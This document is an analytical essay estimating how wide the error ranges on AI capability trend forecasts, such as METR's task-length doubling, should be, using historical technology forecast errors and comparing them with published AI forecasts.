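These give standard deviations of about 1.5 and 2.4, or factors of 4.5 and 11. If the best model can now do one-hour tasks, the median forecast for three years from now is 35-hour tasks. About two-thirds of outcomes should fall between 8 and 160 hours with the lower volatility, or between 3 and 400 hours with the higher one.

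Dividing the log error by the drift converts the error into years. An error of 1.5 is 1.3 years of progress at this rate, and an error of 2.4 is about two years. A forecast can therefore be very wrong about the level AI reaches in a given year but only moderately wrong about when AI will reach a given level.

The next table repeats the calculation for a doubling time of four months, which is closer to the recent pace. It keeps the six-year window so that only the doubling time changes.

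| Doubling time | Fit used for volatility | K | Median rise in three years | One-standard-deviation error | Error in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Log-log | 0.57 | 35-fold | factor of 4.5 | 1.3 years |
| 7 months | Straight line | 0.92 | 35-fold | factor of 11 | 2.1 years |
| 4 months | Log-log | 0.86 | 512-fold | factor of 10 | 1.1 years |
| 4 months | Straight line | 1.60 | 512-fold | factor of 69 | 2.0 years |

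The errors in level are much larger for the faster trend, but the errors in time hardly change. A four-month doubling time usually comes from only two or three years of data. With a three-year window, the errors rise to factors of 13 and 110 in level, or 1.2 and 2.3 years in time.

#### Why even this range is rough

Both trends are faster than any in the sample, so their volatilities are extrapolated. The closest case, DNA sequencing, was more volatile than either fit predicts. If AI had DNA sequencing's ratio of volatility to speed, K would be 1.17 and the three-year error for a seven-month doubling would be a factor of 22. With the ratio for transistors, K would be 0.57, the same as in the log-log fit. The expected error therefore depends more on which older technology AI resembles than on any other input.

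The formula is also approximate when a forecaster has to estimate the volatility. In Farmer and Lafond's simulations, it worked reasonably well for windows longer than 15 years, but the window here is six years.

Large errors are also more likely than a normal distribution implies. When volatility is estimated from six yearly changes, the central 95% of the Student's t distribution extends 2.57 standard deviations each way instead of 1.96. This calculation doesn't strictly apply to a volatility taken from other technologies, but such a value is at least as uncertain. With the t distribution, the 95% range for the seven-month doubling trend after three years extends a factor of 49 either way on the log-log fit, compared with 19 under a normal distribution. The bottom of the wider range is slightly below today's level, so it includes the possibility of no progress.

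### How the range compares with published forecasts and outcomes

AI forecasters have generally published much narrower ranges. Kwa and colleagues forecast that AI would reach a one-month task length in mid-2029, with an 80% range about two years wide. The same formula gives an 80% range roughly four to seven years wide for the 4.3 years between the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and that date.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* extends its capability scale three years, to October 2028, and converts the result into a task length of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The top of that interval is less than twice the central estimate. For a doubling time of about four months, the borrowed formula would put the top of a 95% range at 85 times the central estimate, even with the lower volatility.

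These ranges are narrow because they mostly measure uncertainty within one model of the trend. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of METR's results, compares forecasts from different curves. If the logarithm of task length rises in a straight line, the central date for reaching one-month tasks is September 2028, with a 95% interval of March 2028 to May 2029. A curve that bends upward moves the central date to November 2027, and a curve that levels off almost never reaches one month. The choice of curve can therefore shift the forecast by more than the width of the stated interval, and the data available at the time could not show which curve was right.

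The errors of two AI trend lines are now known, so we can check how unlikely those errors were under the formula. The last two columns give each error in standard deviations.

| Trend line | Years ahead | Error | With log-log volatility | With straight-line volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's task length, doubling every 212 days | 1.7 | 5 times too low | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| OpenAI's 2018 compute trend, doubling every 3.4 months | 2.6 | 290 times too high | 2.4 | 1.2 |

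Both errors are ordinary under the straight-line volatility, but under the log-log volatility the first is fairly large and the second is rare. Two cases are too few to calibrate a range, and the 2018 trend is famous because it failed. Still, the two cases favour the wider, straight-line range. Their errors were in opposite directions, so they give no reason to shift the forecast up or down.

The task-length error may also be smaller than it looks, because it relies on estimates of how long the tasks take people. If those estimates are double the true times, both versions of the formula would have easily covered the error.

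### The case for carrying the errors over

People who trust AI trend lines often argue from the success of similar forecasts elsewhere. The 2026 review says that extrapolation has done reasonably well in neighbouring fields and gives Moore's law as its example. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, offers as a best guess that quantitative trend extrapolation has a better record than intuition alone. The group's *Beyond The Last Horizon* responds to the criticism that it relies too heavily on straight lines by calling a straight line a good place to start.

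Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts help defend extrapolating from only six years of AI data. They forecast up to 20 years ahead from six yearly figures, and their formula described the errors well. Their sample included transistors, computer memory and other fast-improving technologies, and the pooled errors include some from trends that broke.

The argument about short windows is partly right. A forecast from six annual values has the same statistical weakness whether the series is long or new. But six years from the middle of a long record, such as American milk prices, are different from the first six years of a series that may not last.

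The old tests contain some evidence about changes as large as AI's. Four of the 53 technologies (transistors, DRAM, hard disks and DNA sequencing) had average rates fast enough to improve at least 35-fold within some of the forecast horizons. They account for about 520 of the 6,391 forecasts. That is enough to show that very large improvements can be forecast, but nearly all of these forecasts are for transistors and DRAM, and the semiconductor industry is known for its steady improvement.

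The point about breaks is weaker because AI trends seem to change pace more often than the older technology trends did. Growth in training compute slowed after 2018, while growth in computing per dollar, task length and a broad index of capabilities sped up between 2024 and 2026. If breaks are that common, the straight-line volatility may be too low for some AI trends.

Few writers on AI use the measured error rates. LessWrong's page on *Technological forecasting* cites the Performance Curve Database as perhaps the most systematic attempt at extrapolation, then warns that an exponential looks the same as the early part of a curve with a ceiling. Cunningham (2025), in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, lists Farmer and Lafond's work as a source of historical data that stops in 2013. Cunningham wants to use such data as a baseline for measuring AI's effect on other technologies, rather than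 for forecasting AI. If AI becomes useful for research, the costs of many other technologies should start falling faster than before.

### Reasons to expect larger errors

#### Records hide bad years

A record can only improve or stay level. Suppose the best new model each year has a log task length of 0, 1.2, 0.9 and 2.8 over four years. The record stays at 1.2 in the third year instead of falling to 0.9. The standard deviation of the yearly changes is 1.12 for the models' results but 0.83 for the record, so a forecaster who used the record would underestimate the volatility of the results.

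This matters less for a very fast trend, because a year of normal progress usually outweighs a bad result. With a drift of 1.19 and independent shocks, the best model of one year would do worse than the previous year's best only about 2% of the time if K is 0.57, and 10% of the time if K is 0.92.

The larger danger is that progress stops. AI Impacts found that the record temperature for superconductors plateaued for 27 years from 1988, and that the record for light intensity plateaued twice, for 17 and 19 years. If AI task length stayed flat for three years, the forecast would be 35 times too high, an error of 2.4 standard deviations with the lower volatility and 1.5 with the higher one.

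The formula assumes that the forecaster knows the latest level exactly, but measurements are noisy, and a model can set a record partly by luck. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) says many people overstate the precision of its measurements, and gives one model a range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If this is a 95% range, including that uncertainty raises the three-year error from a factor of 4.5 to about 5, or from 11 to 12. Even a very imprecise starting point therefore matters less than the uncertainty about later progress.

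A bias that changes over time distorts a trend more than a constant one because it alters the slope. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' results by up to 20% but changed earlier models' results less. The results are also becoming more sensitive to modelling assumptions, according to the post, as models become too capable for the tasks.

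#### People choose measures that show progress

Forecasters have no trend to extend when scores on a test stay at zero. They are therefore more likely to extend a measure that has already risen smoothly, and that smoothness may be partly luck.

Progress after publication is a fair test of this objection, because nobody could have used it to choose the measure. The evidence is mixed, since METR's trend sped up after publication but OpenAI's 2018 compute trend ended almost immediately.

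Publication can also change what companies do. *How to game the METR plot* argues that AI companies already focus on the kinds of work METR measures, and that a company could raise its score by training on similar tasks. The post counts only 14 tasks of the lengths that mattered for the best models at the time, so one or two extra successes would noticeably lengthen a model's measured horizon. If companies trained this way, the trend could continue as forecast while ability at other work improved more slowly.

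Choosing a familiar measure can also make a forecaster expect too little. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* reproduces a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do, which omits programming, mathematics, image generation and answering questions. A forecaster who projected progress only on the abilities in that table would have missed most of what AI became useful for.

#### Spending cannot keep growing at this rate

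Most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending, and spending growth is likely to slow as budgets get larger. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* notes that bottlenecks could slow the growth of compute around 2030, although its author expected the recent, faster growth in the length of tasks AI can complete to continue for the time being.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) offers a way to estimate the effect of slower compute growth. In its model, the logarithm of task length rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, because companies also need compute to discover better algorithms. If budgets stopped growing and compute rose only as fast as chips got cheaper, compute would grow about 1.5-fold a year instead of fivefold. Task length would then double about every 29 months instead of every seven, and would rise 2.4-fold over three years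 instead of 35-fold.

A complete freeze in spending would make the trend forecast 15 times too high, an error of 1.8 standard deviations with the lower volatility and 1.1 with the higher one. The borrowed range therefore includes a freeze, but under a normal distribution the formula gives only about a 4% to 13% chance of an outcome that low. Someone who thinks a freeze is more likely than that would need to lower the bottom of the range.

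Kwa and colleagues expected limits on compute to slow the trend, but thought that training models to act more independently, and eventually automating AI research, would probably speed it up.

### Years or amount of progress

At their average rates, 48 of the 53 technologies would improve about 11-fold or less in 20 years. A three-year AI forecast covers a 35-fold change. The cause of the errors determines whether we should treat the AI forecast as a short forecast or an extremely long one.

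A war or a recession is about three times as likely in three years as in one, however fast a technology is improving. If surprises like these caused all the forecast errors and were the same size for every technology, a technology's volatility would not depend on how fast it improves.

Other surprises come from progress itself, since each doubling might need a new invention that turns out to be easier or harder than expected. If every doubling adds an independent surprise of the same typical size, a technology that improves four times as fast has four times the variance each year and twice the volatility. K then rises with the square root of the speed of improvement, and the uncertainty from these surprises depends on how many doublings the forecast covers.

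The table applies these two rules to a seven-month doubling, starting from a technology with the median drift and median volatility, both 0.07. The other two rows use the fitted relations. The last column shows how many standard deviations METR's 212-day trend was off by in November 2026.

| How volatility depends on speed | K | Three-year error | Error in time | METR's miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
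| Not at all (errors grow with years) | 0.07 | factor of 1.2 | 2 months | 13 |
| Square root of speed (errors grow with progress) | 0.29 | factor of 2.1 | 8 months | 3.2 |
| Speed to the power 0.72 (log-log fit) | 0.57 | factor of 4.5 | 1.3 years | 1.6 |
| Straight-line fit | 0.92 | factor of 11 | 2.1 years | 1.0 |

Comparing forecast errors only by how many years ahead the forecasts looked would be a serious mistake. Forecasts for an ordinary chemical were typically off by about 20% after three years. For AI task length, a 20% error would mean getting the date right to within two months, and METR's error was much larger than that.

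Measuring by the amount of progress works much better, but the resulting range still looks too narrow. In the log-log fit, the exponent was 0.72 with a standard error of 0.06, clearly above the 0.5 required for this rule to hold. So fast technologies were more volatile than their number of doublings would suggest. Adding back the slow, volatile technologies that the sample excluded would lower the exponent but barely change the estimate for AI, which depends mainly on the few fast technologies.

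Ceilings are a different kind of risk, one that clearly depends on the amount of progress. If training budgets keep doubling, the money will run out after a certain number of doublings, whether they take three years or thirty. The random walk has no ceiling, so its error range does not reflect how close one is.

### What a mechanism would add

A commenter on *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, rejects extrapolation without a causal explanation as "mysticism". Anthropic's annualized revenue grew 300-fold in three years, from $100 million to $30 billion. Six more years at that rate would bring it to $2.7 quadrillion, about 24 times the size of today's world economy. The commenter adds that investors cannot reliably profit by extrapolating from the past three years of a share price.

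The share price example is a good reason not to assume that trends generally continue. But for technology costs, forecasts from trends without an explanation did much better than chance, so it is wrong to dismiss those trends as uninformative. The revenue example is mainly an argument against long forecasts from short records, which the formula also penalises. Another commenter replies that nobody needs to extend the revenue trend indefinitely, because a few more years of it would already mean that AI was doing a large share of the world's office work.

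Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* argues that the best forecast comes from understanding the process. For example, an engineer could have worked out that ramjet aircraft would reach their limit at about 3,500 km/h, but no one could have inferred this from earlier speed records. When forecasters lack such knowledge, the essay recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

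The rule assumes the present is a random moment in the trend's life. If a trend has lasted t years, the chance that it ends within the next s years is s/(t + s). For a seven-year-old AI trend, that gives a 22% chance of a break within two years and 30% within three. The commenter objects that a driver ten metres from a wall should not expect to travel another hundred just because the last hundred were clear. That is right, but the driver can see the wall, and the rule is for people with no such information. AI forecasters have some, since they know at least something about budgets and chip supply. The rule also gives only the chance of a break, not whether progress would then slow down or speed up.

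Knowing that a limit exists is much less useful than knowing when progress will reach it. The same essay describes official forecasts that repeatedly predicted that solar installations and falling birth rates would level off early. It also discusses *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026), which fitted an S-curve to METR's data and attributed the apparent exponential growth to the arrival of models that reason before answering. According to the essay, the next model released was already far from the curve. The paper had said its main aim was to find the turning point, not to make accurate forecasts, but a wrong turning point still means the explanation failed. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* had criticised forecasts based on straight lines, but its author added a note in 2026 saying "It looks like I was wrong!"

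Forecasts from more detailed models can also change a lot without new data. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project changed how it models the automation of AI research, and its median date for fully automated coding became three to five years later. The group said the modeling change had affected its views more than new evidence had. The shift is larger than the one-to-two-year error calculated above for METR's trend, although the milestone was further away. The group still starts from METR's trend, then considers reasons it might bend down, such as slower growth in compute, or up, such as AI speeding up research.

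Farmer and Lafond expect causal theories to improve forecasts eventually, and offer their own method as a benchmark for them. Nobody has yet shown that a causal model of AI is more accurate than a simple trend line in a hindcast. The largest publicly known training run did not grow between July 2025 and September 2026, so a forecaster who applied the compute model to public training runs alone would have expected a slowdown. Instead, measured task length rose about elevenfold between August 2025 and November 2026. The compute model might still be right if total spending on research computing is the better measure of compute.

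A causal explanation is most useful when one of the causes is about to change. Given OpenAI's projection of its compute, the slowdown model predicts that AI will complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than a simple trend line does. A forecaster who accepts the slowdown model could revise the date as soon as companies cut their spending plans. Someone with only the trend line would have to wait until several AI models fell below it, then decide whether the shortfall was noise.
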